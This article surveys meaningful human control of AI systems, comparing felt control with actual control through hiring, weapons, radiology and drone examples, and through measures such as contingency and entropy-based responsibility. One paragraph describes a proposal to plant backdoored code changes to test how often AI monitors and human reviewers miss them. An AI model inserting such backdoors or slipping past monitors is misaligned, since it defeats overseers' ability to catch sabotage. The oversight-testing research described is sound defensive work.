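# Meaningful human control of AI systems: experienced control and actual control

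## What is the difference between feeling in control of an AI system and being in control of it?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that an automated system respond to relevant human reasons, and that someone can rightly bear responsibility for what it does. Campaigners and diplomats first applied the phrase to weapons. Researchers now apply it to cars, hospitals, hiring and other settings where software makes decisions that matter to people. The easiest evidence to collect on whether a system meets the requirement is a person's own report of being in control, but that report can be wrong. People can feel in control of a system that would behave the same way without them, or feel like bystanders while closely steering one.

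*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that screens job candidates by recorded video interview. Software scores each candidate by correlating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. The employer sets a passing score and the software lists the candidates who pass, but nobody at the company gets an explanation of the scores.

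Suppose the company also has a recruiter who reads the list of names each Monday and clicks "approve". No list goes forward without her click, and if asked, she would probably say she runs the selection. In a year she has not added or removed any names. The same people would have reached the next round if the software had sent its lists on without her approval.

Her record of approvals would look the same whether she had studied every candidate and agreed each time or had no idea what to object to, so it can't show whether she was in control. Her experience of the job and her influence on who gets hired are separate, and we can't infer one from the other.

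### Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

According to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. Critics of these weapons doubted that a machine could tell combatants from civilians, and many thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. They also feared a "responsibility gap", in which a weapon kills the wrong people and no one can rightly be blamed. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) treats closing that gap as the purpose of meaningful human control.

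States have still not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference of the UN weapons convention ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will choose its legal form later. The International Committee of the Red Cross still calls for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", though the phrase has no universally accepted definition and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

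Much of the later research builds on a definition by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a human presence is not enough for meaningful control. An operator who only pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on is "in the loop", and the system may even depend on the push, but the operator has neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. Someone with real causal influence can also lack meaningful control if they don't understand what the system can do.

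Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophy of free will to identify what is missing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process beyond one person's mind to include machines, designers and operators, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

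**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. This means that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. A good record is therefore not enough to establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated photos of wolves from photos of huskies without error, but did so by checking for snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare proper tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not in humidity. If the hiring software's scores depend on facial expressions that have no bearing on the work, the software fails this condition even in a year when the new employees happen to do well.

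**Tracing** requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person who designs or uses the system and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. That person need not have been at the controls. A drunk driver, for example, is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Likewise, a pilot who neglects to check whether the cockpit systems will let him do his duty may be responsible for a later collision. If the designers were at fault, they are responsible. Nobody in the hiring company understands how the scores arise, so a search for the responsible person would have to continue to the vendor, and might fail there too.

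The reasons a system tracks can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's, so a system can be under meaningful human control while the person at the screen has almost none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that control is relative, since one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. Neither tracking nor tracing requires a feeling of control. Tracing does require understanding, which is a state of mind, but the recruiter's confidence that she runs the selection does not help to satisfy either condition, though whether it should count for something is disputed.

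### Objective control, perceived control and the experience of control

Psychologists were distinguishing these ideas long before the weapons debate. In *A guide to constructs of control*, Skinner (1996) reviewed more than 100 terms and separated three concepts that researchers had often confused. Objective control is the control a person actually has, given the situation and their own abilities. Perceived control, which Skinner also calls subjective control, is how much control the person believes they have. The experience of control is what the person feels while trying to bring something about.

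People can believe they are in control of an AI system without feeling in control of it. The recruiter may believe on Sunday evening that she runs the selection, but feel on Monday, as she clicks through forty names before a meeting, that she is just going along with the software. Research on AI tends to group the belief and the feeling together. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "experienced, or subjective control". Grouping them is convenient, but if people are questioned an hour after the task, their answers may reflect only what they believe.

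Skinner's framework also distinguishes the agents, means and ends of control, which divides control into two links, one between agents and means and the other between means and ends. *The relationship between perception of control and mood* describes them as competence ("am I effective") and contingency (are my actions effective). Control needs both. A recruiter may know the interface perfectly but lack contingency because her edits vanish when the software refreshes the list. If her edits stick but she cannot interpret the scores, she lacks competence.

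People can have a choice without being able to control its outcome. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023) gave almost 500 undergraduates scenarios in which the goal was a short period of time. Some students had options that all led to the same period, and others had options that led to different periods but didn't know which led to which. The first group's choice made no difference, while the second group's choice affected the outcome but gave them no way to steer it. Someone who pushes a button by reflex is in roughly the same position as the second group.

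*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* found a loose connection between perceived and objective control. Participants were exposed to unpleasant stimulation that one group could influence and another could not. Objective control was fairly reliably associated with higher perceived control. But of the people with no objective control, 52.5% perceived little control, while the other 47.5% fell into classes with medium or rising perceived control. Eight people in the group that could influence the stimulation also perceived little control. Their impression was about right, because they had performed worse at the task and so had little control in practice.

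That experiment could identify mistaken impressions because the researchers had set the amount of control themselves. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* states that an experimenter can show that someone perceives control where there is none only by knowing the actual control and being able to adjust it, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory. So when people say they feel in control of an AI system already in use in a company or a hospital, someone has to measure their actual control separately to find out whether they are right.

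### Four combinations

Experienced control and actual control can each be high or low, and ordinary machines supply an example of every pairing.

| Experienced control | Actual control | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | A bicycle: the rider turns the handlebars and the bicycle turns. |
| High | Low | An office thermostat with no working connection to the boiler: staff turn the dial and feel that they have seen to the heating. |
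| Low | High | A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps to the rooms and hours its owner chose: the owner watches it go by and feels like a spectator. |
| Low | Low | A lift stuck between floors, with a passenger pressing every button. |

Some software controls work like the thermostat. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which controls that had no effect on a system still made users feel more in control. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a related study of a tool that recommends citations, in which users who could adjust the tool's weights judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. This finding concerns relevance rather than control, but it suggests that taking part affects how people see a result they did not change.

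A participant in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of writing with AI, compared the experience to using a cake mix, where the cook didn't have to add an egg but adding one made the cake feel homemade. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a writer credited the software with helping to formulate most of the words in a text, but still claimed around 80–85% of it as theirs because it described their own experiences. That claim is not necessarily an illusion, since a person can have a fair claim to a text's content even if their claim to its wording is weak.

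*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) is the nearest case in recent work to low experienced control combined with high actual control. Twelve people edited images with a tool that, in one condition, used AI to put together a set of adjustable controls for them. Eleven preferred that condition, but as a group they reported significantly lower felt control in it, even though they could adjust, reject or remove anything the AI proposed. One explanation offered in the study is that users kept control over how to adjust the proposals but had less control over how the proposals were produced. If so, the drop in felt control was at least partly accurate, and whether users had high actual control depends on whether one counts only their control over adjusting the proposals or also their control over producing them.

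Satisfaction is also distinct from feeling in control. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports a survey of 153 chatbot users, of whom 78% gave high ratings for satisfaction and only 45% for perceived control. The correlation between the two was .32, which is moderate at best. Researchers therefore learn rather little about whether people felt in control of an outcome by asking whether they are happy with it.

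### Available and exercised control

Actual control further divides into available control, which is what a person could change if they chose to, and exercised control, which is what they did change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision avoidance systems in modern aircraft, which make a plane swerve away from another that comes too close. Pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, but they can override it. A pilot who never overrides it during their career has available control over its manoeuvres on every flight but never exercises that control.

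Neither the recruiter's record of clicks nor her approve button shows whether she is in the pilot's position. To have control, she would need a way to remove a name, some assurance that the change would be kept, and enough time and information to know when to make it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the general point that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has produced does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) similarly distinguishes "limited control", where the person chooses within boundaries the AI has set, from "full control", where the person can remove or alter what the AI contributes.

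Exercised control is also easy to undercount because people often exercise it before the system acts. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner did this when they chose the rooms and the hours. Van den Bosch and colleagues similarly note that people can decide beforehand how and under what conditions a system may act, for situations where events move too fast for supervision or the connection to the machine fails. People may therefore have had a good deal of control, or none, over a system whose log records no human interventions.

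The division matters for blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, among other properties, a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control it. The recruiter has the authority, since every list needs her approval, but she has little of the ability because she gets no explanation of the scores. If the software turns out to discriminate, she could be blamed for the lists she approved.

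### Trust, reliance, locus of control and sense of agency

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Van den Bosch and colleagues favour a definition from research on organisations, in which trust means being willing to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. By that definition, a person can trust a system a great deal and have hardly any control over it. People can also rely on a machine they distrust because they have no time to do anything else.

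Locus of control is a personality trait, a person's general belief that outcomes depend on their own actions (an internal locus) or on luck, fate or other people (an external locus). The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* notes that the original idea concerned what people believe causes events, regardless of whether they believe they can bring those events about. Someone can believe that effort determines most outcomes in life and still feel helpless when using a particular machine.

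Sense of agency is the experience of causing events through one's own actions. Psychologists divide it into an immediate feeling and a later judgement. Outside the laboratory, people use the term more loosely. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asked users of creative AI to define sense of agency, and the most common answers were control of the process, control of decisions, and ownership.

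### Two claims about experienced control

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested ways of measuring meaningful human control in a simulated triage task. They state that experienced control and actual control differ, then make two claims about experienced control and support each with a single citation.

Van den Bosch and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Sharan and Romano, claim that locus of control influences both people's trust in machines and their self-assessed control over them, meaning the control they report in a rating or an interview. Evidence of an influence on trust would not establish an influence on self-assessed control. Van den Bosch and colleagues also describe locus of control as the way people attribute "opportunities to exercise control over machines", which is much narrower than the general belief about life that the term usually refers to.

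Van den Bosch and colleagues also propose a method they call "simulated recall", more commonly known as stimulated recall, in which a researcher shows people records of a past event, such as photos or video, and asks what was going on. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Lyle for the view that such questions give insight into how a person experienced an interaction. They add their own claim that a researcher can use the method to assess subjective control. The researcher would show the human leader of a team the critical moments of a task and ask whether there was enough time, whether the relevant information was available, and whether the leader is content with what the team decided.

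## How can actual control be measured?

Researchers have proposed several measures of actual control. Some cover the control available to a person and others the control that person exercises, so the same person can score high on one and zero on another.

### Contingency

The simplest measure is contingency, which is the probability of an outcome if a person acts, minus its probability if they don't:

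ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Zero means that acting makes no difference. A negative number means that acting makes the outcome less likely, which is also a form of control.

Suppose the recruiter who approves the hiring software's weekly lists starts striking off names. Of the candidates she leaves on the list, 90% get an interview. Of those she strikes off, 10% still get one because a manager invites them anyway. The contingency is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she has a lot of control over who is interviewed. If the software restored every deleted name overnight, both rates would be 90% and the contingency would be zero, however many names she had struck off.

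Psychologists can calculate contingency exactly in the laboratory because they set the probabilities themselves. In *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, Jenkins and Ward (1965) gave people 60 trials with a choice of two responses, each followed by one of two outcomes, and asked them to judge how much the responses controlled the outcomes. Outside the laboratory, the calculation needs cases where the person acted and cases where they didn't. The recruiter removed no names in a year, so her record lacks the cases needed for half of the formula. To get them, someone would have to remove names on purpose and see what happens.

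Even a record of cases with and without an action can mislead, because people often act in response to circumstances that also affect the outcome. Drivers mostly brake hard when a crash is near, so crashes may be more common after hard braking than without it, even though braking prevents crashes. High contingency also doesn't guarantee that a person can steer the outcome. Some of the undergraduates in Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock's scenarios could not, despite high contingency.

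*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a test of available control that doesn't require probabilities. The paper models a person and a machine as one computation that pauses at certain points for the person's input. A pause is a "real query" if different answers leave the system with different possible outputs. For example, a route planner that offers one route to accept or reject makes no real query, and the paper calls the driver's role trivial monitoring. A planner that offers several routes and adopts the driver's choice makes one real query, and a planner that takes the driver's input throughout the planning makes many.

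Under Chiodo and colleagues' test, the power to stop the system doesn't count as a real query. That seems too strict for some purposes, since the power to prevent a weapon from firing may be most of the control that anyone wants over it. They themselves call stopping a crucial safety role. The test is also hard to apply from the outside because, as they warn, a machine could ask a person many questions and then ignore or even invert the answers.

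### The share of the outcome that comes from the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a joint outcome comes from the human. They call this share causal responsibility, which they distinguish from a person's assigned duties and from legal liability. The model, published in final form in 2020, uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

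Entropy is highest when every result is equally likely and zero when the result is certain. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the products and reverse the sign:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because guessing heads is nearly always right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

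Conditional entropy, H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty that remains about Z, on average, for someone who already knows Y. In Douer and Meyer's model, Z is the action finally taken and Y is everything the automation contributed: its measurements, its analysis and the action it selected. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose a system recommends A or B equally often, and a person follows it 95% of the time in both cases. A and B are then each chosen half the time, so the decision has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 95% confidence, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Dividing this by the original 1 bit gives the person's share, about 0.29. If the person followed every recommendation, the share would be zero. The share isn't proportional to the number of disagreements. It is 0.08 when the person follows the system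 99% of the time and 0.47 when they follow it 90% of the time.

The formula gives odd results at the extremes. Someone who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores zero, because the recommendation still predicts every decision perfectly. Someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. The model attributes all randomness to the human, so a slip of the finger also raises the score. A high score shows that the automation did not determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that the person had a reason for what they did.

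Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who always has the final word. The operator and the machine receive different evidence, and each has a detection sensitivity (d′), the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the share of a perfectly rational operator falls below 20%. When it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. The operator's authority is the same in every case, but a rational operator has less reason to use it as the machine's relative sensitivity increases.

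The operator's share rises again if the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently from the operator, for example by caring less about hitting civilians. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10% when the two have similar decision thresholds, but 40–50% when their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. The score is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator objects. Douer and Meyer note that this result does not account for time. In practice, an operator who is distracted for ten seconds prevents an attack if the weapon needs approval, but permits it if the weapon fires by default.

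### Theoretical, measured and subjective responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors and had to reject defective items. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective ones were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, a lot for some students (d′ = 1, "weak" in the table below) and only a little for others (d′ = 2.3, "strong"). A red or green light showed the verdict of a classification system. All 60 students in the first experiment worked with both a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly.

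The second experiment tested two strong systems with 30 students, who all got the harder rectangles. One system had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones.

Theoretical responsibility is the share the model predicts for a perfectly rational person. Measured responsibility is the same formula applied to what the students did. Subjective responsibility is the average of three ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much the students contributed and how little they depended on the system.

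| Experiment | Student | System | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

In both experiments, the model's predictions were mostly close, except for weak students with a strong, well-matched system. These students should have left nearly everything to the system, but they contributed more than 40% of the outcome. This made their work worse, so exercising more control is not always an improvement. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by obeying the light.

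The students' ratings followed their measured contributions closely, with a correlation of .94. This gives some support for using self-reports, but the correlation is across six group averages, and a group's average can be accurate even when some members rate themselves too high and others too low. The two scales also have no common unit, so there is no way to tell whether a rating of 2.5 out of 7 is too high or too low for a contribution of 46%. The ratings do show that students noticed which system left more of the work to them.

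The students may have noticed it indirectly. Douer and Meyer analysed statistically which factors linked the experimental conditions to the ratings, and found that how good the system seemed mattered more than the students' measured contribution. In the second experiment, the system's perceived quality accounted for about three-quarters of the indirect effect. If people judge their own contribution mainly by the quality of the machine, they could misjudge it when a poor system looks impressive. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas the recruiter never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed.

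### Does agreeing with the system mean having no control?

Two hypothetical radiologists each use software that recommends diagnoses. One examines every scan before looking at the recommendation, and the other signs off without examining the scan. Over a month, the software makes no mistakes and both radiologists agree with it every time. Both score zero on Douer and Meyer's measure, and no calculation based only on recommendations and decisions could distinguish them, because their records are identical.

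A value of zero is defensible as a measure of exercised control, because the patients would have received the same diagnoses without either radiologist. But it is clearly wrong as a measure of the careful radiologist's available control, since she or he would have overruled the software if it had made a mistake.

A defender of the model could reply that a month without mistakes is too short, but this reply is weaker when the software is good. If the software erred in 5% of cases and the careful radiologist caught every error, her score would rise to about 0.29 (assuming that the two diagnoses are equally common and the errors fall evenly between them). If it erred in one case in a thousand, she would score about 0.01 even if each catch saved a life, because entropy depends on how often she disagrees with the software and not on what is at stake.

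*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) comes closer to an answer with a measure for single events, where there is no distribution of past decisions from which to calculate entropy. It compares the probabilities a person would assign from the system's information alone, from their own information alone, and from both together. The person's share of responsibility is higher the further the combined judgement is from the system-only judgement, relative to its distance from the person's own.

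Suppose the software's evidence points to a tumour with 90% probability, and so does the careful radiologist's own reading. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and a tumour was as likely as not beforehand, together they justify a probability of about 99%. Her reading contributed as much to that result as the software did, so her share is 0.5. Her colleague has no information of his own, so he stays at the software's 90% and his share is zero. This measure does distinguish between them, but it requires an investigator to know what each of them saw and what they should have concluded from it. It also assumes that people combine information optimally, which the students in the earlier experiments did not.

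Because investigators usually see only what a person did, Douer and Meyer add a score for how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. They mention the bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. If most such warnings are false alarms, ignoring one may have been reasonable. The score helps with assigning blame, but it doesn't measure control, since people can act reasonably or unreasonably whether they have a lot of control or very little.

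A more direct way to test whether people would catch an error is to plant one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies where AI agents do much of the work and other AI systems help to monitor them. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and record the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to the fix. These times matter because reviewers have no control over damage that is done before they spot the problem.

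Planted errors would distinguish the two radiologists within days. To credit a human with the result, though, testers need to know which flaws reached the human and which ones the AI monitors had already stopped. They also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to 80% of all items will catch about 80% of the planted flaws even without reading them. A reviewer who objects to 80% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones is telling them apart. The difference between those two rates is again a contingency, this time between a flaw and the reviewer's objection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly treats detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem, the same framework that supplies d′. The remaining weakness is realism, since people may be more alert when they expect a test, and planted errors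 may be easier to spot than the ones a real system makes.

### Compliance with outside guidelines

Evaluators can also measure normative control by comparing a team's decisions with guidelines from an outside authority, as Van den Bosch and colleagues did in their triage task. The comparison takes little effort if the guidelines are clear and, unlike entropy, it accounts for the quality of the decisions.

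But compliance can occur by luck. If a guideline favours one of two patients in each case, someone who tosses a coin will comply half the time on average, and will comply at least eight times in about one of every 18 sets of ten cases. Compliance can also come entirely from the machine. If well-designed software follows every rule, a dispatcher who sleeps through the shift will have a perfect record. At a minimum, evaluators need to know how well the system would have complied without the person. They could also change the guideline and see whether the decisions change with it, since a system that complied by coincidence would probably decide as before. This test is close to what the tracking condition requires.

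Low compliance is ambiguous too, because a doctor who departs from a guideline for a good reason may be exercising more control than one who follows it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating whether a team's behaviour matches the human's own moral values, which may differ from the documented guidelines. Evaluators can't look those values up, so the paper suggests asking team members afterwards whether the decisions were ethically appropriate. The evaluation then relies on self-report again, and people may come to approve of decisions they had no part in.

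### The conditions for effective oversight

A different approach is to ask whether a person has what control requires. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
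- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which risks are present and what would reduce them.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risks they are there to reduce.

These conditions give a sensible result for the careful radiologist, who can meet all of them even in a month when she never disagrees with the software. The recruiter lacks epistemic access, even if her edits take effect.

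Fitting intentions are a requirement of good oversight more than of control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. The overseer does the job badly but has a lot of actual control over who is admitted. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so the overseer is responsible for the result.

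The conditions are hard to measure. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the conditions down into questions an organisation could answer. Does the relevant information reach the overseer in time? Can the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly? Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and is intervention feasible given its cost and effort?

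An organisation can answer such questions on paper and still be wrong. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its operator attended a course, but a trial is needed to show whether the operator presses the button in time.

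Asking the overseers is another easy option. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about their situation, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than people who had one. Their impressions differed in the direction their actual choice would predict, but they are still reports of experienced control.

### Control in advance and in real time

All these measures become harder to apply when people give their instructions beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control allows more time to think but leaves people with less information about the circumstances. Van Diggelen and colleagues also find no clear boundary between a machine carrying out a human decision and making a new one. A guided torpedo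 carries out a decision that someone made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship has to interpret more, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has to interpret more than the mine.

Contingency, or how much a person's choice affects the outcome, depends on when one measures it. Suppose an officer at a briefing forbids a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone then flies without a radio link. The officer's choice at the briefing makes a large difference to how the drone flies, but nothing the officer does during the flight makes any difference.

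A deeper problem with the entropy measure is that its result can depend entirely on where the analyst draws the line between person and machine. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might program it each evening to clean either upstairs or downstairs, equally often, and it always follows the program. The owner's share is 1 if the program counts as the owner's contribution, but 0 if it counts as part of the machine, because the machine's variables then predict the output completely. The measure also gives no value for a standing instruction that is set once and always followed, which is about the firmest control a person can have. If the owner chooses "upstairs" once and never changes it, the output has no entropy and the formula divides zero by zero.

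We can't tell from compliance scores whether the control came from the operator, the person who wrote the mission plan or the programmer. When people exercise control before the mission, Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to that earlier moment. The officer at the briefing needs to foresee what the drone will meet, so Van Diggelen and colleagues ask whether people who exercise prior control can predict the moral context accurately enough.

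People can also exercise control after a system has made its decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone monitors many cases and then retrains or redesigns the system. A developer who does this may influence thousands of later decisions, possibly without ever intervening in an individual one.

One way to measure actual control is to assess everyone involved, not only the operator. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a cascade model for automated driving that evaluates how far each person connected with the system can exert meaningful control and produces a score from the results. Drivers are "proximal" controllers, close to the vehicle's actions, while designers and regulators are "distal" ones.

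## Why do people feel more or less control over a machine than they have?

A driver can judge how much control they have over a car only from what they meant to do, what they did and what happened next, since they have no contingency score or entropy calculation to consult. These clues are usually reliable, because when an event follows a person's action and matches their intention, the action usually caused it. The clues mislead when a machine would have produced the intended result anyway, or when a person's influence takes effect so slowly or indirectly that they don't notice it.

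### Comparing predictions with results

According to the comparator model, the brain uses each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the senses will register, then compares the prediction with what they do register. If someone moves a mouse to the left and the pointer goes left, the two match and the person feels that they moved the pointer. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, explain that a mismatch weakens this feeling and a large enough mismatch removes it. Researchers have used the model to account for delusions of control in schizophrenia. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, quote a patient who said of their own fingers picking up a pen, "I don't control them".

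The comparison can mislead in both directions. A machine that obeys every command half a second late produces mismatches, so its user may feel less control than they have. A machine that does what its user expected produces a match, so the user may feel in control even if they had no influence on it. When the recruiter from the hiring example clicks "approve", she expects the list to go forward, and it does. She can't learn from this whether the list would have changed if she had objected. Contingency depends on what happens both when a person acts and when they don't, but the comparator only uses the occasions when they act.

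### Inferring control after the event

The psychologist Daniel Wegner put less weight on signals from the motor system. In his account, people infer after an event whether their intention caused it, much as they infer any other cause. They tend to conclude that they caused something if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought was consistent with what happened, and no other cause stands out.

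Wegner and two colleagues tested this in 2004 by having people stand in front of a mirror, wearing a smock, with their arms at their sides. A helper behind them reached forward through the sleeves, so the helper's hands appeared where their own should have been. Some participants heard instructions describing each movement before it happened. Wen and colleagues recount that these participants reported a sense of control over the hands, although they hadn't moved.

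People can also feel less control than they have. Coyle and colleagues mention Ouija boards, where people move the pointer with their own hands but feel that they contribute little to its movement. Wegner's account offers an explanation, since each person can see several other hands that might be moving the pointer.

### A feeling and a judgement

Matthis Synofzik and colleagues combined the two accounts in 2008. They proposed that signals from movement and the senses produce a **feeling of agency**, which requires no reflection and mostly stays in the background. People then form a **judgement of agency**, such as "I did that", by combining the feeling with their beliefs and their knowledge of the situation. A pianist has the feeling with every note but may make the judgement only when someone asks who played a wrong note.

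According to a related theory by James Moore and Paul Fletcher, people rely more on the clues that are more reliable. Signals from the body are reliable when a pointer follows the hand at once. They are little use to someone who asks an AI system for a report and waits two minutes for it, because nobody can predict the report's wording well enough to compare the prediction with the result. That person has to judge their control from other evidence, such as the quality of the report.

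### Intentional binding

Psychologists can ask people to rate how much control they think they have, but to measure the feeling of control, they often test how people perceive time. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people press a button and hear a beep shortly afterwards, they perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier. Haggard called this **intentional binding**. If something else makes the finger move, such as a magnetic pulse applied to the brain, the press and the beep tend to seem further apart than they were.

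Coyle and colleagues describe two ways to measure the effect, one of which is the clock method. People watch a dial whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, and report where the hand was when they pressed a button or heard a beep. They also report the times of presses that cause no beep and beeps that follow no press, because people misjudge the timing of single events too. Subtracting those errors leaves the shift that comes from linking the two events. When Coyle and colleagues played a beep 250 milliseconds after each press, 18 people judged the press to be about 7 milliseconds later and the beep about 36 milliseconds earlier than they did for single events, for a total binding of 43 milliseconds.

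The other method is to ask people how long the interval lasted. An estimate that is too short indicates binding. Asking takes less time and leaves people's eyes free for a task, but it is less robust and can't show which of the two events has shifted in perceived time.

Neither method requires anyone to mention control, so participants can't tailor their answers to how much control they think they should feel. But researchers then need another reason to believe that a shortened interval reflects a feeling of control, and they disagree about whether it does.

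Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues challenged the link in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). People in virtual reality pressed a button, watched a replayed virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves, although in a follow-up experiment people reported more agency when they had pressed it. A NeuroBanter post by a co-author of the study, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), attributes the effect to "causal binding", the idea that the brain pulls together any events it takes to have a common cause, whether or not anyone intended them.

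In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) could not reproduce the result in three experiments with 26 people each. In the experiment closest to the original, the average estimate was 378 milliseconds when people pressed the button, 410 when they watched the hand and 411 when no hand appeared. They conclude that intention does matter, and suspect that an imprecise hand tracker affected the original study.

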